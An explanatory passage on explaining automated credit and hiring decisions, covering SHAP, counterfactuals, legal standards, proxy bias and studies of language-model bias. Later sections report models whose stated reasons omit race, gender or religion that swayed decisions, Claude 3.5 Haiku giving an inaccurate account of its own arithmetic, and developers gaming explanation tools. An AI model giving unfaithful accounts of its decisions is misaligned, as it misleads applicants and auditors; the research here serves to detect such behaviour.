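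The weights always add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average. Lundberg and Lee also proved that only one way of assigning weights, within a broad family of methods, has a certain set of desirable properties. That result made SHAP look less arbitrary than its rivals, but it leaves open how to calculate v, and there are two common ways. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, set them out:

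- The interventional version lets the remaining inputs vary as they do across the whole population, whatever values the fixed inputs have.
- The observational version lets them vary only as they do among people who share the applicant's fixed values.

Exact calculation is slow because the number of sets doubles with each added input and passes a million at 20 inputs. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known, and that the usual approximation assumes the inputs are independent. Most people who use SHAP therefore get interventional weights, which the standard software produces.

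### Postcode and income

The choice between the two versions can change the explanation an applicant gets. Suppose a model takes two inputs, postcode (0 or 1) and income (0 for low, 1 for high). It approves everyone in postcode 1 (output 1) and refuses everyone else (output 0). It does not use income. In the bank's data, half the people live in postcode 1 and have high incomes, and the other half live in postcode 0 and have low incomes, so the average output is 0.5. An applicant from postcode 0 with a low income gets 0, so her weights must add up to −0.5.

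In the interventional version, fixing her postcode first lowers the average from 0.5 to 0, and fixing her income afterwards changes nothing. Fixing her income first leaves the average at 0.5, because her postcode still varies over the whole population, and fixing her postcode then lowers the average to 0. The postcode accounts for the whole fall in both orders, so it gets −0.5 and income gets 0.

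In the observational version, fixing her income first leaves only people with low incomes. They all live in postcode 0, so the average score drops from 0.5 to 0, and fixing the postcode next doesn't change it. Income gets −0.5 in this order and 0 when the postcode is fixed first, which averages to −0.25. The postcode also gets −0.25.

A letter based on the observational weights would tell her that her income counted against her as much as her address. If she found a better-paid job and applied again from the same flat, the bank would refuse her again, because the model doesn't use her income. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that this version of SHAP can give large weights to completely irrelevant inputs.

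The interventional weights are clearly better for the applicant, because she asked what the model did with her application. The observational weights suit someone who wants to know which facts about a person let an outsider predict a refusal, and income is one of those facts.

They have a weakness too, because the software calculates them by running the model on low-income people in postcode 1, and the data contain none. A model's scores for such people can be almost anything, because there were no data to check those scores against. The table compares four models that a bank might have trained on these data.

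| The model approves | Interventional weights for the refused applicant | Observational weights | What would get her approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone in postcode 1 | Postcode −0.5, income 0 | −0.25 each | A different postcode |
| Anyone with a high income | Postcode 0, income −0.5 | −0.25 each | A high income |
| Only people with both | −0.25 each | −0.25 each | Both changes |
| Anyone with either | −0.25 each | −0.25 each | Either change |

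Each real person in the data gets the same result from all four models. The observational weights are also the same for all four. The interventional weights identify the models that use only one input, but they are the same for the model that requires both advantages and the model that requires either one. An applicant with −0.25 beside each input would not know whether she had to move house and double her salary, or whether either change would be enough.

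Günther and colleagues proved a more general version of this. When two inputs always match, a developer can alter the SHAP weights by changing the model's outputs for combinations that never occur, without changing the output for any real person. For the same reason, a developer can use the trick Phillips and colleagues describe, which is to build a model that behaves well only on an explanation tool's artificial cases.

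### What would have had to differ

The last column of the table contains counterfactual explanations. Wachter and Mittelstadt had denied that the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, but in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) they and Russell still proposed that organisations give people counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not a human took part. In their example, a bank tells someone with an income of £30,000 that it would have lent to her if her income had been £45,000. She can check whether the bank has her income right, argue that the threshold is unfair, or try to earn more, without knowing how the model works inside.

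To find such a statement, a program looks for an altered application x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real application, f is the model, y′ is the output the applicant wanted, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The first term is large when x′ misses the wanted output, and λ sets how much that counts. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. The procedure resembles training in reverse. In training, the data stay fixed and the program adjusts the model, whereas here the model stays fixed and the program adjusts the data.

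The result depends on how d measures distance. A £1,000 change in income and a one-year change in age are not obviously comparable, so somebody has to choose a common scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the typical spread of that input across the population (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results. This measure tends to produce counterfactuals that change only one or two inputs, which makes them easier to read.

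One test compared several distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year results from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. One student had a grade average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. With plain squared distance, the program reported that he would have reached the average prediction with a grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. With the spread-adjusted measure, it reported that he would have reached it with the same grade average and an exam score of 34.9. Both statements were true of the same model, but only the second described a student who could exist, because American grade averages normally stop at about 4.

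Even with a sensible measure, there are usually many counterfactuals. On the bank's simple scorecard, the refused applicant scored 50 and needed 80. She would have reached 80 with debt payments of 30% of her income instead of 45%, with three and a half years in the job instead of two, or with three years in the job and debt payments of 40%. All three statements are true, but none gives the only reason for the refusal.

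The bank chooses which counterfactual to give her. If it sells debt-consolidation loans, it has a motive to mention only the debt. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, chosen with consideration for what they can change. An applicant can't change her age, for example. They leave the method of choosing to later work. Even if the bank were required to give the nearest counterfactual, it could still influence the choice, because it also picks the measure of distance.

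A true counterfactual can also be bad advice. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats each input as if it could change without affecting the others. Suppose the applicant learns that she needed debt payments of 30%, and gets there by taking a better-paid job. Her years in the current job fall to zero, and her score becomes 100 + 0 − 60 = 40, which is lower than before. Wachter and colleagues chose not to require a model of causes and effects because they thought an accurate one would be very hard to build and even harder to explain to a layperson. Leaving it out matters a good deal to someone planning two years of her life, but hardly at all to someone checking her file for errors, since one entry can be wrong whatever the others are.

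### What feature weights can and cannot show

Methods that answer different questions often disagree in practice. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found that popular methods frequently differed over which inputs mattered most, how they ranked and the direction of their effect. Most of the data scientists interviewed for the study had no principled way of deciding between the methods. An organisation that can choose its method after seeing the results can therefore pick whichever explanation suits it.

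Disagreement does not show which method is wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore asked whether feature weights can answer two specific questions people use them for: whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether a small change in the input would affect the output at all.

Even when a model has only one input, the weight an explanation gives that input doesn't show how the score would change if the input changed. Suppose a bank scores people on debt alone, the average score is 70, and the applicant gets 50. The weights must add up to the difference between her score and the average, so debt gets −20. It would get −20 however the model scored people with slightly more or slightly less debt. Paying some off might raise her score, leave it unchanged, or even lower it if the network had learned something odd about people with debts like hers.

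Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general result for every method whose weights add up in this way and that treats each input separately when the model does. Such methods include SHAP and also integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference case to the real one. For any weight and any behaviour near the applicant, some moderately flexible model has both. No rule based on the weights alone can therefore guarantee better results than a coin flip in deciding whether an input matters, across all the models that might have produced those weights. A coin flip is right for half the models in which the input matters and half of those in which it does not, so the two rates sum to 1, and no such rule can guarantee a higher sum.

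That result covers the worst case, and the methods might work better on real models. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. For each network they took 20 cases, changed inputs by up to 10% of their range, and compared the effect on the output with what each method's weights suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and simple measures of local sensitivity did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the images. Nobody could have known in advance which method would work on which dataset.

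People read SHAP weights as predictions of what small changes would do, though a defender can fairly reply that SHAP was never meant to predict this and that it correctly divides up the distance from the average. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took weights near zero to mean that dropping an entry condition would not affect the measured benefit of treatment. A refused applicant who reads "debt: −20" will naturally conclude that she should pay off debt.

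Changing an input and rerunning the model is a more reliable way to learn what that change does. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated the number of runs needed for a model with ten inputs whose output cannot change faster than its inputs. About 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. A bank can run its own model that many times, but an applicant has to depend on the bank, a regulator or a court to do it.

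Correlated inputs cause a further problem when a bank retrains its model. In the postcode example, a model based on postcode and a model based on income are equally accurate, and small chance differences in training may determine which one the bank gets. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, gives a short, computer-checked proof that in such a case no ranking of inputs can at once be faithful to each model, the same across equally good models, and free of ties. A faithful ranking puts postcode first for one model and income first for the other, so it changes between them. Any ranking that stays the same must either misdescribe a model or rank the two inputs equally.

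An applicant wants to know why the model refused her, so stability might matter to her only if the bank retrains every few months. She could then spend a year acting on a perfectly faithful letter, only to find that the new model decides almost every case the same way but on different grounds.

Günther and colleagues went further and asked whether readers learn anything new about the model from an explanation. A faithful explanation can still be useless, such as "The bank refused you because the model's output was a refusal."

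Under their definition, the reader starts with every model the bank might be using, given what the reader already knows, and rules out those that would have given this applicant a different output, then those that would have given a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the models left after the second step are less flexible, as a group, than those left after the first. They measure flexibility, technically called Rademacher complexity, by labelling random cases with coin tosses and checking how well the best model in the group can match the labels. If the group can still match random labels as well as it could before the explanation, the explanation has not narrowed down how the bank's model treats anyone else.

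For a model that is just a weighted sum, a single explanation giving the weights reveals everything, because the same weights apply to everybody. For flexible models the results are bleak:

- SHAP weights are not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. They are informative if the reader knows that the tree is shallow.
- Statements of the model's local sensitivity to each input are not informative about smooth models in general. They become so if the developer also discloses limits on how sharply the output and that sensitivity can change.
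- An ordinary counterfactual is not informative about either kind of flexible model, since it reveals the output for one more imaginary person and nothing about her neighbours.
- A guaranteed *nearest* counterfactual is informative, because it implies that every smaller change would also have led to a refusal. Practical software searches for a close one and offers no such guarantee.

Günther and colleagues interpret this as support for a broader conjecture that only simple models have useful explanations for every case. The conjecture is informal, and their proofs cover particular methods and families of models. They also do not measure how much information an explanation carries, so they cannot say how simple a real bank's model would have to be.

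Their definition is also stricter than an applicant may need. If the bank tells her truthfully that she would have received the loan with debt payments of 30%, she has learned one fact about the model, and it may be the only one she wants. Under the definition, this explanation is uninformative because she can't reliably infer from it what the model would decide at 29%, or for her neighbour. Günther and colleagues reply that all these methods produce an explanation by examining how the model behaves on other inputs, so it is reasonable to judge them by what they reveal about that behaviour. This is persuasive for an auditor who wants to know how the model treats people generally, but less so for one borrower, as long as the model stays the same and she can make exactly the change described.

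### Whether the methods meet the legal standard

None of the laws described earlier names a method, so judging whether a method satisfies them requires turning their wording into testable properties. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) attempted this for the EU's AI Act in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They concluded that an explanation under Article 86, which gives affected people a right to one, should name every input that influenced the output and no others, stay much the same for similar cases, and be short. They then rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on such properties and combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1.

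SHAP scored highest for Article 86, at 0.80, followed by Anchors at 0.68. Anchors gives a short rule under which the output nearly always stays the same. LIME's ratings come to 0.40 by the same formula, largely because it got the lowest possible mark for stability. DiCE, which generates varied counterfactuals, got the same stability mark because different runs produce different answers.

These scores compare the methods with one another, and Sovrano and colleagues warn that they do not prove compliance. The ratings are judgements based on the literature. ChatGPT drafted them and the three researchers revised them. SHAP's full marks for faithfulness apply only to exact values, whereas banks whose models have many inputs mostly use approximations. Even exact values can give weight to an input that has no influence on the output, as the observational weights do in the postcode example.

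Günther and colleagues judge the current methods much more harshly under the same law. They find it hard to imagine that these methods could be appropriate under the AI Act unless the developer supplies more, such as a guarantee that the model is simple or that the explanation holds for similar cases. The two papers do not really contradict each other, because SHAP can be the best of ten methods and still fall short. They differ on what Article 86 demands, however. The article requires little about the model itself, so a court might accept less than either research team expects.

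*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compares several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability, and concludes that each requires explanations to have different properties. It also finds that existing methods do not fully satisfy any of them and are particularly weak on faithfulness. In the United States, Regulation B requires the reasons stated in a refusal letter to be the real ones. In the postcode example, a letter that cited income would break this rule, while one based on the interventional weights would name the right factor.

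A lender whose model has a modest number of inputs could defend the reasons it gives by calculating interventional weights, rerunning the model to check that changing the inputs it names changes the outcome, and keeping the results for a regulator. A lender that reports SHAP's output for a deep network without checking it has no grounds for claiming that its reasons are true.

Some lawyers and computer scientists think that even accurate lists of weights are the wrong kind of explanation, because people challenge decisions with arguments. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, favour systems that set out arguments for and against an outcome, so that the person affected can dispute a particular premise. They accept that nobody has yet properly tested such systems in courts. They also read the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems as encouraging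 developers to make a system understandable by design instead of explaining it afterwards.

### Using a readable model instead

The main reply to the problems above is to use a readable model, one simple enough that its rules or weights are themselves the explanation, like the scorecard. If post-hoc explanations are reliable only for simple models, a bank could use a simple model and would not need to reconstruct the reasons for its decisions.

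The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She called for an end to post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions because they can be "misleading and often wrong" (quoted in Günther and colleagues). She argued that an explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model, so nobody would need the original. If it matches in only 90% of cases, it is wrong for one person in ten, who cannot tell that it is wrong.

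Her standard example of what readable models can reveal comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on the records of pneumonia patients to predict who was likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home some of the patients most at risk.

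The most accurate model in that project was a neural network. It scored 0.86 on a measure of how often a model ranks a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived, compared with 0.77 for a simpler statistical model. The researchers still decided against using the network on patients because it had probably learned the same thing about asthma, and nobody could tell what else it had learned.

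*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015) returned to the problem with a generalised additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, with a few extra terms for pairs of inputs. A doctor can see from the curve for age, or the single number for asthma, exactly what it adds to anyone's risk. The asthma effect appeared again, and doctors could have removed it by editing one term. On the pneumonia data, the model scored about 0.86, slightly ahead of a random forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. By 2015, safety therefore required almost none of the large loss of accuracy that researchers had accepted in the 1990s.

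LIME might have found the asthma problem too, as it found "Posting", but only if somebody had asked about a patient with asthma, and its explanation would have been an approximation. The additive model shows the effect to anyone who reads it through. But a readable model can be just as wrong as an opaque one, so someone still has to read it and know enough medicine to see that the number is dangerous.

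Researchers disagree about how much accuracy is lost by using readable models. Lundberg and Lee motivated SHAP by observing that complex models are often the most accurate on large modern datasets. Rudin argues that this is seldom true for tables with meaningful columns, such as income or number of missed payments. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to predict reoffending. A few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, though neither was right much more than two-thirds of the time. Her team also entered a readable model in a 2018 competition to explain credit-risk predictions, and reported that it was about as accurate as the opaque models they tried.

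She also has a theoretical argument. For many tables of data, a large number of different models are almost equally accurate, and it would be surprising if none of them were simple. An accurate, readable model is therefore likely to exist, though not guaranteed, and a bank would have to look for it. Having so many models of similar accuracy also makes rankings of inputs unstable, which counts against post-hoc explanations. For lending, the evidence is good enough that a bank choosing an opaque model ought to show how much accuracy it gains.

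Banks have reasons not to look for a readable model. Such a model is easier for competitors to copy and for applicants to game, and building a good one takes skilled work. Some simple-looking models are also hard to read. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that when hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand it, even if every weight can be inspected.

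Large language models are harder to explain than scorecards. Each input to a scorecard has a fixed meaning, so one number is enough to show how an extra year in a job changes the score. The inputs to a language model are fragments of text, and what a word contributes depends on the words around it. "Not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence or, in "not only", leave it almost unchanged. People have built readable models that classify texts by counting words, but these models can't write a letter or answer a question about a contract. Systems that can do these things have billions of weights, and nobody has produced a readable model that does them comparably well.

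Post-hoc methods only partly carry over to language models. LIME can delete words from a prompt and record how the probability of a particular answer changes, to show which words mattered to a yes or a no. When the output is three paragraphs of advice, there is no single score to divide among the words of the prompt, and a list of influential words would not explain why the model gave that advice.

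## Whether explanations reveal bias

In July 2015 the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish man in his thirties who was trying to buy building materials online. When he asked why, the company first replied that it did not have to give him a reason, then that it had relied on a rating produced with statistical methods, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*. He complained to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year.

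Because the man had no record of missed payments, the scoring system rated him by his age, gender, mother tongue and place of residence, according to how common bad credit records were among people who shared those traits. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have received the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish.

In March 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ordered the company to stop, under threat of a €100,000 fine. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* reports that the tribunal classed the practice as direct multiple discrimination. The company said it would appeal but never did.

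The counterfactual explanation that exposed the bias in this case came from the ombudsman's inquiry. The company's own account had led the man to think that his address decided the matter. Its country manager told the Finnish news outlet MTV Uutiset that the company had expressed itself badly and that the customer had drawn the wrong conclusion. The ombudsman could find the real pattern because gender and language were inputs, each with its own points, and because an official had time to get the details. A year later, Finland's data protection ombudsman found that the company's notices still did not let applicants understand the grounds for a decision, according to the European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019).

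### Six hundred truthful letters

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. It refuses anyone who has lived at their current address for less than two years, without considering their group. More people in group A rent their homes and move often, so the rule excludes 400 applicants from group A and 200 from group B. The bank writes to all 600 and truthfully tells them they were refused because they hadn't lived at their current address long enough.

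Nothing in any one letter suggests bias. Someone who collected all 600 could not detect it without knowing each person's group, and even then could not be sure. If 2,000 people from group A had applied, 400 refusals would be a rate of 20%, the same as in group B. To see the disparity, an investigator needs to know the group of every applicant, including those the bank accepted, who never got a letter.

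The investigator also needs enough cases to rule out chance. If the bank treated two groups of 1,000 applicants alike, chance would typically produce a gap of about 2 percentage points between their refusal rates, so a gap of 20 points is not luck. With ten applicants in each group, four refusals in one and two in the other is also a gap of 20 points, but chance would often produce one that large. A loan officer who reads a handful of explanations a day has roughly that few cases to compare.

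Time at current address is a proxy here, a permitted input that carries information about a protected trait (a characteristic, such as gender or ethnicity, that discrimination law covers). Half of all applicants belong to group A, but among those who moved recently two-thirds do, or odds of 2 to 1. That is weak evidence about any one person, but several proxies together can be strong evidence. Suppose a model uses three inputs that each give 2 to 1 odds of belonging to group A and are unrelated to one another within each group. An applicant with all three belongs to group A at odds of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If the bank sent her the feature weights, she would see three modest, ordinary-looking entries.

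Using a proxy is sometimes justified. An insurer needs a postcode to estimate flood risk, whoever lives there. European law generally allows a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group if the rule is a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim. The Finnish ombudsman warned, MTV Uutiset reported, that judging people by where they live could discriminate indirectly by ethnic origin. A dispute over the address rule would be about whether it predicts repayment well enough to justify the extra refusals. A refused applicant in group A knows from her letter which rule to question, but not that it excludes her group twice as often.

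### Whether people notice

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help people recognise a proxy. Participants saw a model's prediction beside each loan application and judged whether the applicant would repay on time. Most of the data came from the lending website Prosper, but the researchers added either the applicant's gender or university, and some of the universities were women's colleges. They trained the model to be biased against women or against people from women's colleges. In half the conditions, participants also saw a bar chart of how far each entry had pushed the prediction towards "complete" or "late".

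In each round, the model predicted that two of the five female applicants and three of the five male applicants would repay on time. Nobody could reasonably infer bias from a difference of one person, so participants who recognised the bias had to rely on the charts or their own suspicions.

The charts helped people notice the unfairness when the biased entry was gender, but not when it was the university. In both cases, people who saw the charts agreed with the model's biased predictions more often than people who saw no explanation, and made less fair decisions. So a person could see that gender counted against an applicant, think it unfair, and still agree with the model.

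Before a second round of ten, the researchers told participants that the model had treated men and women unequally. They also told some of those who saw universities how strongly each university was associated with gender. People who learned both facts were much better at recognising the bias through the proxy, as were people who got only part of this information but also had the charts. They then predicted repayment for more of the disadvantaged applicants. Some of the improvement may have come from hearing that fairness was at issue. Still, the facts that helped were statistics about groups, which somebody first had to calculate from many cases.

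Recognising bias doesn't guarantee a fairer decision either. Goyal and colleagues describe a study published by Schoeffer and colleagues in 2024, in which explanations that highlighted protected traits made people think the system was less fair. People overruled the system more often when they thought it was less fair, even where this made the outcomes less fair. If a model is biased against women but predicts that a particular woman will repay a loan, overruling that prediction adds to women's disadvantage. The explanations gave people a reason to distrust the model in general but did not indicate which predictions to reject.

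In these experiments, the entry that carried the bias was at least on the page. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case in which users don't know what to look for. A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in the training data but has no real connection with the right answer. They planted such patterns in partly artificial datasets, trained models that verifiably relied on them, and then tried three kinds of explanation:

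- feature weights
- tests of whether a concept that a person has named matters to the network
- lists of the training examples that most influenced an output.

None of the explanations was effective at revealing that a model used the planted pattern when the user did not already know about it, especially when the pattern was hard to see, like a blur in the background of an image. The feature weights also wrongly suggested that some models used the pattern. An auditor who relied on these explanations could therefore approve a faulty model or reject a sound one.

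LIME could expose the classifier's reliance on "Posting" because each word is a separate input, but a blur is not. If an explanation highlights an object's pixels, the picture may look much the same whether the network used the object or the blur around it. Tests of named concepts can detect reliance on blur only if somebody thinks to test for it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation on this task, and gives a more hopeful assessment of whether some of them may work. A bank whose data are in named columns starts from a better position than someone examining images, but the women's colleges in Goyal's experiment were also in a named column.

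### Language models that screen job applicants

A language model can infer a protected trait from a name, a college or phrasing, even when the application doesn't state it. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested language models on CVs that differed only in details signalling the candidate's race or gender, mainly the name. The models had to decide whether to offer an interview, and every prompt included an instruction against bias. In a simple version of the task, the instruction kept the gaps between races and genders close to zero.

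The gaps returned when the prompts became more realistic. Karvonen and Marks added a real company's name, its location and text from its careers page, and in some tests told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points. The gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 points to 11. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on one company's careers page was the cause, but the gaps were about the same after they deleted it.

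Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning of three commercial models, even in conditions where the gaps were statistically significant. They checked the reasoning by searching for keywords and by having GPT-4o review the text. They also examined a setting where Claude Sonnet 4 selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the demographic signal reversed the decision for 63 CVs, and the model's reasoning did not acknowledge the signal's influence in any of them. Turpin and colleagues had earlier found the same kind of omission in models' explanations for stereotyped answers.

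Karvonen and Marks also altered the internals of four open models. As a language model reads a CV, each layer turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over texts about people of one race, did the same for the other, and took the difference as a direction associated with race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. Then, while the model was reading a CV, they changed each list v to

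v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where u is the direction, scaled to length 1, v·u is how far v lies along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If texts about white people averaged 2 along this direction and texts about Black people averaged 6, b would be 4, and the edit would put every CV at 4. The rest of the list would stay as it was.

This edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every case, and typically to less than 1. It also lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

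The edit also helped identify a proxy for race. When Karvonen and Marks made the CVs anonymous and added only membership of a college's alumni network, the open models favoured people from two historically Black colleges over people from two mostly white ones. Neutralising the race direction, which the researchers had found using a separate set of texts, removed most of this gap too. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college, not just responding to its prestige or region. The edit requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could not try it on the commercial models whose reasoning they had searched.

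Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance to look for race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated that choice:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes traits that might influence the decision.
2. It writes two versions of each application, one that makes the trait more prominent and one that removes it.
3. The model under test decides on both. If the trait has no effect, any reversals should go about equally in each direction, so a lopsided count is evidence of influence.
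4. Another model checks whether the reasoning cites the trait as a ground for the decision. A trait with a statistically significant effect counts as an unmentioned bias if the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the reversals.

Arcuschin and colleagues ran this procedure on seven models for hiring, loans and university admissions, with up to 2,500 applications per task. They found unmentioned biases by gender and by race or ethnicity in all three tasks, again in favour of women and minorities. In hiring, these biases mostly shifted acceptance rates by 3 to 5 percentage points. They also found biases that earlier studies of these tasks had not tested for. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved more loans when the application was written in formal language, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Another model, QwQ-32B, favoured Spanish speakers for a software job whose description did not mention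 languages.

Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that had identical finances but a different sentence about religion. It refused one and gave the applicant's debts as the reason, then approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed his debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When changing the sentence about religion reversed the decision, its explanations cited religion only 12.4% of the time. An applicant who read the reasons for his own refusal would probably not learn that religion had affected it. An auditor who read a hundred such reversals would expect about a dozen to cite religion, so the explanations may still be worth reading in bulk.

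A model can mention a trait and still be biased. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related trait in 6% of ordinary decisions, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. The procedure found no unmentioned biases in Grok's admissions decisions, largely because Grok mentioned most demographic factors, but Arcuschin and colleagues say the underlying biases still exist. Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, and a reader can't tell from the text whether that is true.

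All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, fair or not, so someone still has to judge whether a lender should be allowed to prefer formal prose. Paired tests caught 85% of the hidden biases that Arcuschin and colleagues planted in one model, so the tests offer some protection against models built to give innocent explanations.

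### Testing outcomes directly

Researchers used paired applications to test human employers long before anyone tried them on language models. Goyal and colleagues cite the best-known example, by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who found that a CV with a white-sounding name was more likely to get a callback than an otherwise identical one with an African-American-sounding name. Because only the name differs, a consistent gap in callbacks shows that the name, or something the reader infers from it, caused the difference, even if the decision-maker gives no explanation.

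But it would find nothing wrong at the bank with the address rule, because the bank would treat two copies of an application with different names and the same address history identically. Comparing refusal rates would reveal the gap, though not its cause. The table shows what each method would reveal about three ways a lender's model might disadvantage a group.

| How the disadvantage arises | Reasons given to one applicant | Paired applications that differ only in the trait | Refusal rates by group |
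|---|---|---|---|
| The model awards points for gender, as in Finland | Gender, if the reasons are faithful and complete | Different decisions in borderline cases | Probably a gap, mixed with other differences between men and women |
| The model uses time at current address | The address, with no mention of any group | No difference | A gap, with no indication of its cause |
| A language model reacts to names but writes about debts | Debts | Different decisions in some cases | Possibly no gap, if other differences between the groups cancel it out |

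A gap in refusal rates does not prove that the rule is unfair, but error rates can help show whether it is. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 applicants in each group would have repaid. In each group, the address rule refuses 120 of the 200 who would have defaulted. It also refuses 35% of the good payers in group A (280 people) and 10% of those in group B (80 people). The 200 extra refusals in group A prevent no additional defaults. If instead 400 people in group A and 200 in group B would have defaulted, and the rule had refused exactly those people, the refusal rates would still be 40% and 20%, but the bank would have turned away no good payers.

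A real bank cannot calculate these figures so easily, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can estimate this from similar borrowers it accepted, or lend to a small random sample of those it would normally refuse. It also may not know which group each applicant belongs to. EU law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, and American rules generally stop lenders from asking about race except on mortgage applications.

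Paired tests also have practical limits. Changing one trait without changing anything else is difficult, and Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of their candidate traits after a quality check. Some unlikely combinations still passed, such as a Hispanic-sounding name with a Hindu affiliation. Their procedure also cannot test a trait that neither the language model nor a person proposes, and it can miss small effects.

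A faithful explanation identifies the rule behind a decision, which neither kind of outcome test does. Once an investigator knows that the bank relies on time at current address, she can ask it to rerun all 2,000 applications without that input and see who would be approved and how the predicted defaults change. Explanations that show how the model treated similar people may also help. Goyal and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Dodge and colleagues, such explanations made unequal treatment easier to spot, whereas descriptions of how each feature counted made people think the model was fairer.

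A lender can test outcomes even if it buys its credit scores from an outside agency. Without knowing how the scores are calculated, it can ask the agency to score matched applications, and it can also count its own refusals. Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, has told banks that they are responsible for the legality of their lending decisions whether they use their own methods or an agency's.

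## Asking a language model why it answered as it did

After Claude Sonnet 4 refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about religion, someone at the bank could ask it whether religion had affected its decisions. Its reply would be a self-explanation, meaning the reasons a language model gives when asked why it answered as it did.

When someone asks a language model why it answered as it did, the software adds the question to the conversation and runs the model again to generate new text. The model may draw on some of what its layers computed earlier, because it passes information forward from each fragment of text to later ones. But it keeps no separate record of why it decided as it did, and it can produce reasons for decisions it never made. If a bank employee typed in a refusal written by a colleague and asked the model why it had refused, she would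 probably get equally fluent reasons.

Ordinary training does little to make a model's stated reasons accurate. A model first learns to continue text that people have written, including people's explanations of their own decisions. Developers then adjust it towards replies that human or automated graders prefer. The graders usually see only the text, so they reward a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the model's computation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that neither stage rewards a model for correctly predicting how it would behave in a separate conversation.

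### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic, gave an inaccurate account of how it did simple arithmetic. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it described the method children learn at school, saying that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9.

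The researchers traced the computation behind the answer and found two routes running side by side:

- A rough route estimated the size of the sum. It combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrived at "near 92".
- An exact route dealt only with the last digit. It combined "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and arrived at "ends in 5".

The two results together give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. The model's reply was partly right, since the model did use the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. But the researchers could not find the rest of the procedure described in the reply, and nothing in the traced routes corresponds to carrying a 1.

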